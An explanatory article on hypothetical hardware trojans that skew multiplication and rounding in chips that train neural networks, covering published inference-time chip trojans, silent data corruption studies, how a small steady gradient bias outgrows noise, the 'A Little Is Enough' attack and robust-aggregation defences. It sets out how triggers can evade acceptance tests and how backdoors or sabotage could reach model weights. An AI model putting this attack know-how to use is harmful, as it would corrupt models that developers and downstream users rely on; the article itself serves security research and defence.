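# Hardware trojans that bias the arithmetic of neural network training

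## Training arithmetic and what a trojan in it could change

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, made during design or manufacture. An arithmetic trojan alters the results of multiplication, addition or rounding. In a chip that trains neural networks, it could make these results slightly wrong while the chip otherwise worked normally. The errors would then affect the finished model, because its weights are computed with this arithmetic.

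The relevant chips are accelerators, which are built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of how defective GPUs affect language models.

As of 6 December 2026, there is no known public demonstration of an arithmetic trojan in a training accelerator. This is weak evidence that none exists, because anyone who had built one for use would have no reason to publish it. Without a demonstration, though, the threat is still a hypothesis, and the evidence about it comes from related research. Researchers have put trojans into chips that run trained models, and several groups have studied how accidental hardware errors affect training.

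### One training step

A neural network is a large formula, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a language model with 550 billion weights. Training starts from random weights and improves them by repeating one step many times.

The step begins with the forward pass, in which the accelerator runs a batch of training examples through the network layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is a single number that measures how badly those probabilities fitted the real text.

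Next, the backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient: for each weight, the slope of the loss, which tells training how to change that weight. Large runs spread the examples over many copies of the model on different chips, so the chips then average their gradients. Last comes the update, which in its simplest form is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

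The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of each update. Large training runs use more elaborate update rules, but those also depend on the gradient.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts w × x, and its loss is half the squared error. If w is 0.5, x is 2 and the right answer is 3, the model predicts 1, the loss is 2, and the gradient is x × (wx − 3), or −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises to 0.9. If a faulty multiplier made the gradient 1% too large, the weight would rise to 0.904 instead, and the next step would start from there.

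If the hardware then works correctly, the next step takes a weight of 0.9 to 1.14 and a weight of 0.904 to 1.1424. The gap shrinks from 0.004 to 0.0024 because each new gradient depends on the weight's current value. Training can therefore absorb a single error, but an error that pushes the same way at every step may never fade.

Real layers do this with matrices. If X holds a layer's inputs and W its weights, the forward pass computes Y = XW. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, the backward pass computes GWᵀ, which carries the gradient to the layer before, and XᵀG, which is the gradient for the layer's own weights. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the same three multiplications for each linear layer. Within a training step, an error in XW disturbs the prediction and, through it, gradients throughout the network. An error in GWᵀ reaches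 only the earlier layers, and one in XᵀG reaches only that layer's weights.

Each entry in these matrix products is a sum of many products of two numbers. Nemotron 3 Ultra's layers pass along vectors of 8,192 numbers, so computing one output of a layer that reads the whole vector takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions. The circuit that does this, the multiply-accumulate unit, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum held in a register called the accumulator.

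### Floating-point numbers and the ULP

Chips store these numbers in floating-point formats, the binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent and a fraction, and its value is ±1.f × 2ᵉ, where f is the fraction bits and e is the exponent. Numbers very close to zero follow a slightly different rule. More exponent bits give a format more range, and more fraction bits give it more precision.

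A floating-point format can represent only certain numbers, and the gap between two neighbours is the unit in the last place, or ULP. With p stored fraction bits, the ULP between 2ᵉ and 2ᵉ⁺¹ is 2ᵉ⁻ᵖ, so it doubles at each power of two. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, stores seven fraction bits. Between 2 and 4 its ULP is 2⁻⁶, or 0.015625, and between 512 and 1,024 it is 4.

Rounding π to BF16 is an example. In binary, π is 1.1001001 followed by 0000111…, all times 2. BF16 has room for only the first seven digits after the point, which give 3.140625. The next BF16 number up is 3.15625. The usual rule is to round to the nearest number, with ties going to the one whose last bit is even. Here it picks 3.140625, with an error of about 0.001. A circuit that rounded up instead would return 3.15625, with an error about fifteen times as large. Both are valid BF16 numbers, so you can't tell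 from the result alone which rule the circuit followed.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | ULP between 2 and 4 | π, rounded to nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000024 | 3.1415927 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.015625 | 3.140625 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00195 | 3.140625 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.5 | 3 |
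| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

BF16 and FP16 agree on π only by coincidence. FP8 comes in two versions, and *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients, some of which need its wider range. This division is still usual, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026). FP4 has eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It is usable only because small blocks of numbers share a scale factor, which scales their values up or down to fit FP4's range. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, uses blocks of sixteen.

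Rounding to nearest produces positive and negative errors about equally often, so over many numbers they mostly cancel. A circuit that always rounded up would produce only positive errors, averaging half a ULP. Bias is the average error, and noise is the variation around that average.

A training step rounds in many places. In NVIDIA's FP4 recipe, the chip first rounds the inputs of most matrix multiplications to FP4. It multiplies them block by block, adds the partial sums in FP32, and writes the output in BF16 or FP32. The main copy of the weights stays in FP32, as do the gradients that the chips add up across copies of the model. The extra precision preserves small updates that BF16 would round away. Just above 1, the BF16 ULP is about 0.008, so adding an update of 0.001 to a weight of 1 and rounding to nearest gives 1 again.

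Training tolerates a lot of ordinary rounding error. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4, keeping the final 15% of the network and some other sensitive parts in higher precision. To measure the effect of the coarse format, NVIDIA branched off at three points in the run, switched everything to BF16 and trained on for 74 billion tokens. On average, the two versions' losses differed by less than 0.4%. However, the recipe is designed to keep rounding errors unbiased. It applies stochastic rounding to gradients, which rounds up or down at random so that the average error is zero. In the earlier 12-billion-parameter run, removing this made convergence worse. The direction of errors matters as well as their size, so even a trojan that shifted rounding only slightly is a concern.

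### Trigger, payload and who could insert them

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe a trojan by its trigger (the condition that activates it) and its payload (its effect on the circuit). A rare trigger lets the chip pass ordinary tests. In an arithmetic trojan, the payload would be a wrong sum or skewed rounding. The trigger might be a pattern in the data or a count of operations. A trojan whose payload is too small to notice might not need a trigger.

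The designers of a modern chip buy ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms, exchange design files with other companies, and often have a separate manufacturer make the silicon. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, list four parties that could insert a trojan: the designer, the supplier of a ready-made block, someone who intercepts the design files, and the manufacturer. Often one of them can do it alone. Clements and Lao add that a government might press a foundry or a designer to alter chips meant for export. Whoever controls the compiler that generates the circuit can also add a trojan to it. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, cite documented backdoors in military-grade chips but concede that such incidents have not been widely observed in deep learning accelerators.

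### Trojans in chips that run finished models

The published trojans for neural accelerators all act at inference, when a trained model is in use. Clements and Lao assumed that the trained weights were wired into the chip, where an attacker in the supply chain could read them. Their trojan targeted networks that recognised handwritten digits. When it detected the internal values that one chosen image produces, it changed the outputs of a few neurons (0.03% of those in the fifth hidden layer, on average) so that the chip reported a digit of the attacker's choice. It had no effect on the test images.

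Real accelerators rarely have the weights wired in, and Warnecke and colleagues point out that the model usually does not exist yet when the factory makes the chip. They therefore designed a trojan that the attacker can program later. They added it to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, obtained a trained traffic-sign model, worked out which weights to change, and loaded the replacements into the trojan. As the chip read in the model, the trojan replaced 30 weights, or 0.069% of the total, which made the model classify stop signs bearing a small pattern as right-of-way signs. The trojan increased the circuit's size by 0.24% and did not slow it down. The model file outside the chip was unchanged, so inspecting it could not have revealed the attack.

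Amgain and colleagues split the attack between the model and the chip. They adjusted up to three neurons to give unusually high outputs when a trigger pattern appeared in the image. One hardware trojan monitors a few bits of those outputs, and a second changes the model's final scores. The attack succeeded every time on three image datasets, with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary images, and the extra area and power were as low as 0.01%. These figures are for custom chips in small devices. The threat model excludes commercial GPUs, which do much of the world's training, so how well the results carry over to a data centre is unknown.

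Two attacks from 2026 come closer to arithmetic. One of them, *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026), altered the output of a compiler that turns neural networks into circuits. The trigger counts how often the chip has been used, and one version of the payload adds a fixed number to the score of one class. Once the count reached five, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 92.96% to 10.12%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The compiler's check missed the trojan because it runs a single input and resets the circuit each time, so the counter never reached five. An attacker could set a much higher count or add a much smaller number to the score. A training run does far more arithmetic than any acceptance test, so a trigger with a high count could stay inactive during the test and fire during training.

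*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes the other attack, which works inside the multiply-accumulate unit. Swapping an adder's input wires leaves its answers correct, because A + B equals B + A, but changes which transistors are under electrical stress and so which ones wear out first. A new chip passes every test, but over the years the stressed transistors slow down until some results arrive too late and the unit returns wrong answers. In simulation, accuracy after four years had fallen by 14% on average for transformers (the design behind most language models) and by 51% for image networks. The attack needs almost no extra circuitry. It is the closest published work to an arithmetic trojan in a training chip. The same kind of hardware does both training and inference, but Heidary and Joardar measured only inference.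 Errors from worn-out transistors are also less precise than a deliberate skew in rounding.

### When the target is training

A trojan that acts during training damages the model's weights, so the damage remains when the model moves to another machine. Replacing every chip in the data centre after the run would not repair the model, and anyone who downloaded it or built on it would inherit the damage. A trojan that acts at inference stays in the chip, so moving the model to another machine removes the problem.

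Warnecke and colleagues needed access to the chip after it was sold, because their trojan had to match one particular model. A trojan that skews rounding doesn't need that access, since rounding works the same way in every model. Sabotaging training is easier in that respect, but the result is harder to predict because thousands of later updates alter the effect of each error before anyone uses the model.

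Experiments with accidental errors give some idea of what those updates do. When faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error signal, this is usually called silent data corruption. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, of 135 million and 124 million parameters, and corrupted the calculations in one layer on one worker. At 1% of the training steps, they picked 100,000 numbers and flipped four random bits in each. They recorded the largest jump in the loss and how much of the difference was left at the end, and compared these with the differences between repeated clean runs, which never agree exactly.

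In the forward pass, the errors that caused the biggest jumps in the loss mostly faded as clean updates followed. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers a transformer uses to decide which earlier words to attend to, barely moved the loss at the time but left the largest differences at the end. In the backward pass, the location mattered much less, and most of the gradients that Xia and colleagues corrupted led to similarly large deviations. Flipping bits at random is far cruder than anything a careful attacker would do, so we can infer little about trojans from the sizes of these effects. But the results show that an operator who watches only for jumps in the loss can miss the errors that do the most harm.

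Xia and colleagues also propose a defence that computes the queries and keys twice and compares the results. It relies on a transient fault not affecting both computations in the same way, so it would not detect a trojan that made the same error each time.

Hardware errors can also change the weights while barely changing the loss. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared training on defective machines with training on healthy ones. The loss stayed similar, but the weights drifted apart and ended at different solutions. This is evidence that hardware errors affect the trained model, but it doesn't prove that they make it worse, since a different solution can be just as good.

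### Three things an attacker might want

The crudest aim is to waste the training run. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into the matrix multiplications of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults looked like harmless noise, while others caused loss spikes (sudden rises in the training loss), divergence or stalled progress. An attacker could want these failures because they waste a rival's machine time and weeks of its engineers' work. But they are easy to notice, and the victim can go back to a saved copy of the model and try other machines. Altenbernd and colleagues also found that recomputing the latest step after detecting a fault works well, but the faults they injected were intermittent. If a trojan produced the same error every time, recomputing on the same chip would not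 correct it.

An attacker might instead let the run finish but make the model slightly worse than it should have been. *LLM-PRISM* warns that small deviations can compound over billions of updates and lower the final accuracy. The victim would struggle to notice, because nobody trains a frontier model twice to compare the results. NVIDIA accepted a loss gap of up to about 0.4% to train more cheaply in FP4, and a trojan that raised the loss by a similar amount would be hard to tell from an ordinary engineering trade-off. Whether a small, steady rounding bias would raise the loss that much or cancel out depends on how it accumulates.

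The most ambitious aim is to plant a behaviour, such as a backdoor, which the model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. Researchers have planted backdoors during training by other hardware means, including faults in memory. For an arithmetic trojan, this looks much harder than the other two aims. Pushing every sum slightly upward does not produce any particular behaviour. The errors would have to depend on the training data and push the right weights in the right direction. This is difficult because, as Warnecke and colleagues note, an accelerator processes fragments of a model without information about where they belong. They solved that problem by having their trojan look for known weights, but during training the weights change at every step.

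## How small gradient errors add up over a run

Each step of a training run adds error to the weights. Bias builds up faster than noise, which partly cancels across steps, so a bias that is tiny next to the noise at any one step can exceed the accumulated noise over a long run.

### Bias against noise

If a weight receives only errors and no correction, a random error of typical size s moves it up or down at each step. Many of these moves cancel, so the total after T steps is typically much less than sT. If the errors are independent, the squares of their typical sizes add up to s²T, so the typical total is s√T. A bias of b per step does not cancel, so it adds up to bT.

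Suppose a run has 100,000 steps, the gradient noise at each step is independent with standard deviation s, and the trojan adds a constant bias b equal to 1% of s. The noise adds up to about 316s, because it grows with the square root of the number of steps. The bias grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it adds up to 0.01s × 100,000, or 1,000s, about three times as much. The two totals are equal after (s/b)² steps, which is 10,000 steps here and would be a million for a bias of 0.1%.

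Training is noisy even on perfect hardware, since each batch is a random sample of the data and gives a slightly different gradient. This noise could hide the bias from an arithmetic trojan, but averaging can reveal it if there is a reference to compare the average with. *Quartet II* (2026), which presents a method for training in FP4, describes such a test. It repeats the same backward pass many times with fresh random rounding, averages the gradients and compares the result with an unrounded gradient. The difference keeps shrinking with more repeats if the rounding is unbiased, but levels off if it is biased. The paper's own method passed, but another published scheme was biased when applied to the backward pass. Because the test needs a correct reference gradient, the operator would have to compute that gradient on trusted hardware.

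### The pull back towards the minimum

Real weights do get corrected, because the gradient changes as they move. The simplest model of this is a quadratic loss, ½k(w − w*)², where w* is the best value of the weight and k is the curvature, meaning how steeply the loss rises around it. The true gradient is k(w − w*), so the pull towards w* grows with the distance from it. If the hardware adds a constant b to every gradient, the weight settles where the sum is zero:

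k(w − w*) + b = 0, so w = w* − b/k

The bias has in effect moved the minimum by b/k. The loss there is higher than it should be by ½k(b/k)², or b²/(2k).

The one-weight model from the previous section has its minimum at 1.5 and a curvature of 4. A constant bias of 0.04 would move its resting point to 1.49 and raise the loss by 0.0002, which hardly matters. If the curvature were 0.004 instead, the same bias would move the weight by 10 and raise the loss by 0.2. The loss of a large network is nearly flat in many directions, and a small bias can do the most damage in those directions.

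The error also takes longest to build up where the loss is flat. With learning rate η and curvature k, each step covers a fraction ηk of the remaining distance to the weight's new resting point, so the shift takes roughly 1/(ηk) steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is two or three steps in the steep case and 2,500 in the flat one. If the run ends sooner, the weight drifts throughout and never reaches the new resting point.

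The pull also limits noise. The weight ends up jittering around its resting point, which raises the average loss by about ηs²/4. Unlike the increase from bias, this increase depends on the learning rate. Large runs usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which removes most of the increase from noise but doesn't undo a shift in the minimum. By these formulas, a bias of 1% raises the loss more than the noise does only where ηk is below 0.0002, which means in shallower directions that take more than about 5,000 steps to recover.

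In *FP4 All the Way*, Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025) derive the same shift and the same increase in loss for biased rounding, and conclude that it leaves an error floor which unbiased stochastic rounding avoids. Their experiments on a 350-million-parameter model gave mixed results. Each layer's three matrix multiplications have six inputs in total, and they tried stochastic rounding on one input at a time. It lowered the loss for three of them, including both gradient inputs, and raised it for the other three, including both inputs to the forward pass. Stochastic rounding makes larger individual errors than rounding to nearest, and in the forward pass the extra noise apparently outweighed the benefit of removing the bias.

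Unbiased noise can also stall training. Chmiel and colleagues calculate that progress nearly stops once the gradient for a typical weight falls below about √3 times the rounding noise. When they switched a 60-million-parameter model to more precise gradients after 1,000 steps, its loss caught up with the full-precision run immediately. Damage from a bias would fade more slowly, because the weights would need another 1/(ηk) steps to return once the bias stopped. In flat directions, the run might end before they do.

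### A theorem for biased gradients

Neural networks do not have quadratic losses, but a similar result holds more widely. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simple update rule from the previous section applied to random batches. They write the gradient that training uses as the true gradient ∇f, plus a bias b, plus noise that averages to zero. Their theorem rests on four assumptions:

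- The gradient changes smoothly as the weights move, at a rate of at most L.
- The squared length of the gradient is at least 2μ times the excess loss (the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum). This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and it rules out plateaus and poor local minima where training could get stuck.
- The variance of the noise is at most σ² plus a multiple, M, of the squared length of the biased gradient.
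- The squared length of the bias is at most m‖∇f‖² + ζ², where m is less than 1. The bias can therefore have one part that scales with the gradient and another that stays when the gradient vanishes.

If the learning rate η is at most 1/((M + 1)L), and the excess loss starts at F₀, then after T steps its expected value is at most

(1 − ημ(1 − m))^T × F₀ + ζ²/(2μ(1 − m)) + ηLσ²/(2μ(1 − m))

The starting error, F₀, fades with each step. A lower learning rate shrinks the last term, which comes from noise. The middle term, which comes from the bias, depends on neither the number of steps nor the learning rate. Setting m to 0, ζ to b and μ to k turns it into b²/(2k), the excess loss in the quadratic example.

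The part of the bias that scales with the gradient is much less dangerous, because it disappears at the minimum. A multiplier that made every gradient 1% too large would act like a slightly higher learning rate, and the one-weight model would still end at 1.5. Far larger distortions of this kind can also be harmless. Ajalloeian and Stich trained an image network using only the largest 1% of entries in each gradient, and it reached the same training error as normal training, but more slowly. Some researchers deliberately bias their rounding so that the errors point downhill.

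A trojan would therefore need a bias that remains when the true gradient is zero. Skewed rounding could produce one, because the gradient for a weight is a sum of contributions from many training examples. Near a minimum these contributions largely cancel, but their rounding errors might not.

The second assumption is the hardest to justify for a neural network, which may satisfy it only in some regions. Without it, Ajalloeian and Stich can prove only that the average squared gradient falls to about ζ²/(1 − m), from which we can infer little about the loss. They also give an example where training fails completely. The loss has a slope of at most 1, and a constant bias of 2 pushes the other way, so a weight that starts outside the central dip moves away forever at any learning rate.

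In their numerical tests, noise often hid the effect of a small bias. They added a constant of 0.1 or 0.001 to the gradients of a ten-dimensional problem and varied the noise. With no noise, the error levelled off where the theorem predicts. With a noise variance of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the noise alone determined the final error when the bias was 0.001. A steady bias has a noticeable effect only once the noise is low enough or the run is long enough.

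### Momentum, Adam and gradient clipping

The theorem covers plain SGD, while large models train with more elaborate rules. Most of these use momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × gradient

With the momentum coefficient β at 0.9, the running average of gradients covers roughly the last ten steps. A constant bias passes through it unchanged, while the noise in any one update falls to about 23% of its former size. This makes the bias easier to see, and some of the defences below rely on that. But successive averages share most of their gradients, so their errors are no longer independent. Over a long run, the total bias and total noise are about the same as without momentum, and the bias overtakes the noise no sooner. Ajalloeian and Stich note that their analysis leaves momentum out, and cite earlier work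 showing that accelerated methods, which use a form of momentum, accumulate gradient errors where plain descent often still converges.

Adam, long the standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's averaged gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Any constant factor then cancels, so a multiplier that made every gradient 1% too large would have almost no effect. An additive bias does not cancel, and its effect depends on its size relative to the weight's usual gradient. If a weight's gradients are around one millionth, a bias of one hundred-millionth is 1% of their size. With a learning rate of 0.0001, that bias moves the weight by about 0.000001 per step, or 0.1 over 100,000 steps, if later gradients don't correct the drift.

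Adam has little effect on where a biased weight ends up. It divides the average gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the weight still settles where its average gradient, including the bias, is zero. But this division makes Adam's steps relatively large where gradients are small, as they often are in flat directions, so the weight can get there sooner.

*On the Convergence of A Class of Adam-Type Algorithms for Non-Convex Optimization* (2018) points out that Adam's updates are biased even on perfect hardware, so finding a bias in them is no sign of a fault. In *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation*, Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues (2024) proved that two related optimisers, Adagrad and RMSProp, can still reach points where the gradient is zero when they use biased gradients, about as fast as with unbiased ones. They stress that the bias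 has to be kept under control, which an attacker would prevent.

Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) used a limit of 1 for a language model. Clipping stops a single corrupted gradient from moving the weights very far, but it does little about a small, steady bias, which barely affects the gradient's length. When clipping acts, it shrinks the true gradient and the bias by the same factor.

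Weight decay helps more because it pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, even in directions where the loss is flat, which limits how far a bias can push the weights. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) proves that the weights stay within a fixed distance of zero for a family of optimisers that cap the size of each step. The weights may still end up far from where they should be.

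### Dilution by averaging

Suppose a run averages the gradients from N copies of the model, each on its own chip, and one chip adds a bias b to its gradients. The bias in the average is b/N. On a quadratic loss with curvature k, training then settles b/(Nk) away from the minimum, which raises the loss by b²/(2kN²). One biased chip among 1,000 therefore raises the loss by a millionth of what it would if it trained the model alone. Later experiments with simulated faulty GPUs measured this dilution directly.

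Averaging gradients across N chips reduces the noise from s, the noise on one chip, to s/√N, because the chips work on different examples and their random errors partly cancel. If every chip has the same bias, averaging doesn't reduce it, so the bias becomes larger relative to the noise. The table gives the figures for 1,024 chips, a bias of 1% of one chip's noise, and weights that receive no correction.

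| Chips with the bias | Bias in the average | Noise in the average | Steps until the bias overtakes the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001s | 0.03s | about 10 million |
| 32 | 0.0003s | 0.03s | about 10,000 |
| 1,024 | 0.01s | 0.03s | about 10 |

*Training with Fewer Bits* (2025) proves that the bias from rounding the weights leaves an error floor that a larger batch does not lower.

How much the bias is diluted therefore depends on where in the supply chain the trojan is inserted. If an attacker tampered with a few machines on their way to a data centre, averaging would dilute the bias, unless those machines also did some of the averaging or applied the final update. A designer or manufacturer could put the same bias in every chip of a product line, and a company that bought only those chips would get no dilution. In very large runs, each copy of the neural network is spread over many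 chips, so N is the number of copies, which is smaller than the number of chips.

### A Little Is Enough

The best-known attack using small, steady errors comes from research on training with untrustworthy participants. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send arbitrary wrong results, through malice or malfunction. A single Byzantine participant can ruin a plain average of the results by sending an enormous number, so researchers designed robust aggregation rules that discard outliers. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed that an attacker could get past the rules of the time without sending outliers.

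Honest workers train on different examples, so they return slightly different values for each weight. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation, σ, of these values and has all the corrupt workers report the mean plus a small multiple of σ. This false value doesn't stand out if some honest values are even further from the mean in the same direction. In the paper's example, 24 of 50 workers are corrupt, so the false value becomes the median if at least two honest values are beyond it. This is usually the case for shifts of up to 1.75σ. The attacker can estimate the spread from the corrupt workers' own results, without seeing the honest workers' data.

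Baruch and colleagues tested small networks on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Their main experiments had 51 workers, 12 of them corrupt. They first shifted the values from all 51 workers and used plain averaging, and accuracy fell. This setup is the closest match to a trojan in every chip.

| Shift in every worker | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
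|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

These shifts are small compared with the disagreement between individual workers, but they exceed the noise in the average. Averaging 51 workers cuts the noise to about 0.14σ, so even the smallest shift in the table was more than three times that at every step. The experiment doesn't show what a bias of 0.01σ, fifty times smaller than that shift, would do.

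Baruch and colleagues found that three rules designed to limit the influence of corrupt workers did worse than plain averaging when a minority of workers were corrupt. Trimmed mean averages only the values nearest the median, Krum picks the one worker whose weights are closest to its neighbours', and Bulyan combines the two. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of workers corrupt and a shift of 1σ, accuracy fell by 45% of its normal value under trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan, 66% under Krum and 28% under plain averaging. Plain averaging lost less because it diluted the false values with all the honest ones, whereas the other rules discarded some honest values.

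The attack could also plant backdoors. The corrupt workers trained their copies to label any image with a bright square in the corner as class 0, and kept each weight within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. On MNIST, the backdoor then worked on at least 99.9% of test images under all three robust rules, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it worked on 81% to 95% of test images, and ordinary accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points. Under plain averaging, the backdoor worked on only 36.9% of test images on MNIST and 7.3% on CIFAR-10, though a stronger version of the attack reached 100% on MNIST.

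In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) tested why such small changes do so much harm. They measured the cosine similarity between the attack's shifts at successive steps, which is 1 when two shifts point in the same direction. It was 0.94 without momentum and as high as 0.999 with it. The spread between honest workers changes slowly, so a shift based on that spread keeps pointing the same way. When they reversed the shift's sign at every other step without changing its size, training converged normally. This is the clearest experimental evidence that the damage comes from accumulation, not from the size of the individual errors.

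### Later defences and their limits

The rules that Baruch and colleagues defeated process each round separately. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that, for any such rule, there are problems on which the final error stays at least on the order of δσ²/μ however long training runs, where δ is the fraction of corrupt workers and σ² is the variance of the honest gradients. As before, μ measures the curvature of the loss, so the error can be larger when the loss is flatter.

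One defence uses gradients from earlier rounds. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, which reduces the random noise from honest workers but not a steady shift, so corrupt workers become easier to distinguish. The server then applies centred clipping, which compares each worker's average with the previous round's result and moves it closer if it is too far away. On CIFAR-10, with 5 of 25 workers corrupt, accuracy under the attack was very close to that of a run with no attackers.

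The proof for centred clipping requires that fewer than about one worker in ten is corrupt and that the corrupt workers stay the same throughout. It also requires the operator to know the variance of the gradients, which *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) calls impractical. Özfatura and colleagues then got around the defence by placing false values near the reference point, which an attacker can predict. This cut test accuracy by up to 33%. They proposed making the reference point harder to predict.

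Newer defences have better guarantees, but the tests remain small. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents a rule that strictly limits the bias an attacker can introduce and is fast enough for large networks. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) describes one that beat trimmed mean by 4.3 percentage points against the 2019 attack, on MNIST with 20 machines. The largest model Malinovsky and colleagues tested was a language model with 38 million parameters. In their image tests, an attacker who could query the robust rule before choosing what to send cut accuracy from 88.1% to 36.5% with that rule, and from 88.7% to 10.0% with plain averaging. Under milder attacks, plain averaging did as well as the robust rule or better.

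Robust rules for combining gradients can do harm even when there is no attacker. The median of a skewed set of gradients differs from the mean, so using it introduces a bias. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models on digits where each class was half as common as the one before. With several of the rules, the models learned only the two most common classes, even though every worker was honest. The researchers warn that language data often produces skewed gradients. A company that trains a language model on its own machines has good reason to prefer a plain average.

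### How much of this a chip could do

The attackers in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) control whole workers. They know which weight each gradient value belongs to, pool results from several machines, and calculate the spread of those values for every weight. A trojan in a multiply-accumulate unit could do none of this. It also could not plant the paper's backdoor, because that required the corrupt workers to train towards a separate goal.

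A chip may not need to measure the spread of the gradients for simple sabotage. Baruch and colleagues calculated the spread to find the largest shift that would go unnoticed, but an attacker content with a much smaller shift could skip that step. Rounding errors also grow and shrink with the numbers being rounded, so they roughly match the scale of the gradients without any extra calculation.

A trojan could be stronger than the published attack in one respect. If a manufacturer put the same bias in every chip, comparing workers would reveal nothing. All of the defences above rely on such comparisons and assume that most workers are honest. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error can be unlimited once more than half are corrupt.

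It is much less clear that the errors would keep pointing the same way. Even if a circuit always rounds up, its effect on a given weight also depends on the signs of the activations and gradients that the rounded numbers later multiply, and those signs change from batch to batch. If the effect on each weight kept changing sign, it would average out, as the reversed shifts did in Özfatura and colleagues' experiment. To do lasting damage, skewed rounding would have to coincide with some pattern in the data or the model that stays the same for thousands of steps.

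## Stochastic rounding with too few random bits

Engineers use stochastic rounding to remove bias from low-precision training, but it adds bias if the chip uses too few random bits. *On Stochastic Rounding with Few Random Bits* (Fitzgibbon and Felix, 2025) showed that an average error of about a thirtieth of a unit in the last place (ULP) can ruin the training of a small language model. This error comes from the simplest way to build the rounding circuit, not from tampering, but it gives some idea of what a trojan in the same circuit could do.

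### Why small updates vanish

Under round to nearest, adding an update smaller than half a ULP to a weight returns the old weight. If the updates stay that small, training stagnates, even though the gradient still gives the direction in which the weight should move. Xia, Massei and colleagues (2022) give an example in *On the influence of stochastic roundoff errors and their bias*, where they minimise (x − 1024)² in an 8-bit format. The format can represent 1,024 exactly, but x got stuck at the eighth step, before reaching it.

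Long sums stagnate in the same way. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (El arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2024) sums as many as 6,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 in FP16. Once the sum reaches 2,048, the ULP is 2, so adding any number below 1 changes nothing. The total stays at 2,048, although the true sum of 6,000 such numbers is about 3,000.

Stochastic rounding keeps small updates from being systematically lost by rounding up with a probability equal to the value's distance from its lower neighbour, measured in ULPs. In BF16, an update of 0.001, which round to nearest would lose, raises a weight of 1 to 1.0078 about 13% of the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After 100 such updates, the weight has moved about 13 times, giving the correct total of about 0.1. However, a single rounding can now be wrong by almost a whole ULP, compared with at most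 half for round to nearest.

### Which recipes and chips use it

Large runs usually keep their main weights in FP32, so they use stochastic rounding mainly to convert gradients to FP4. NVIDIA lists three ways round-to-nearest can bias this conversion: values may tend to lie on one side of the midpoint, small values become zero, and large values get cut off at the format's maximum. NVIDIA still uses round-to-nearest for weights and activations.

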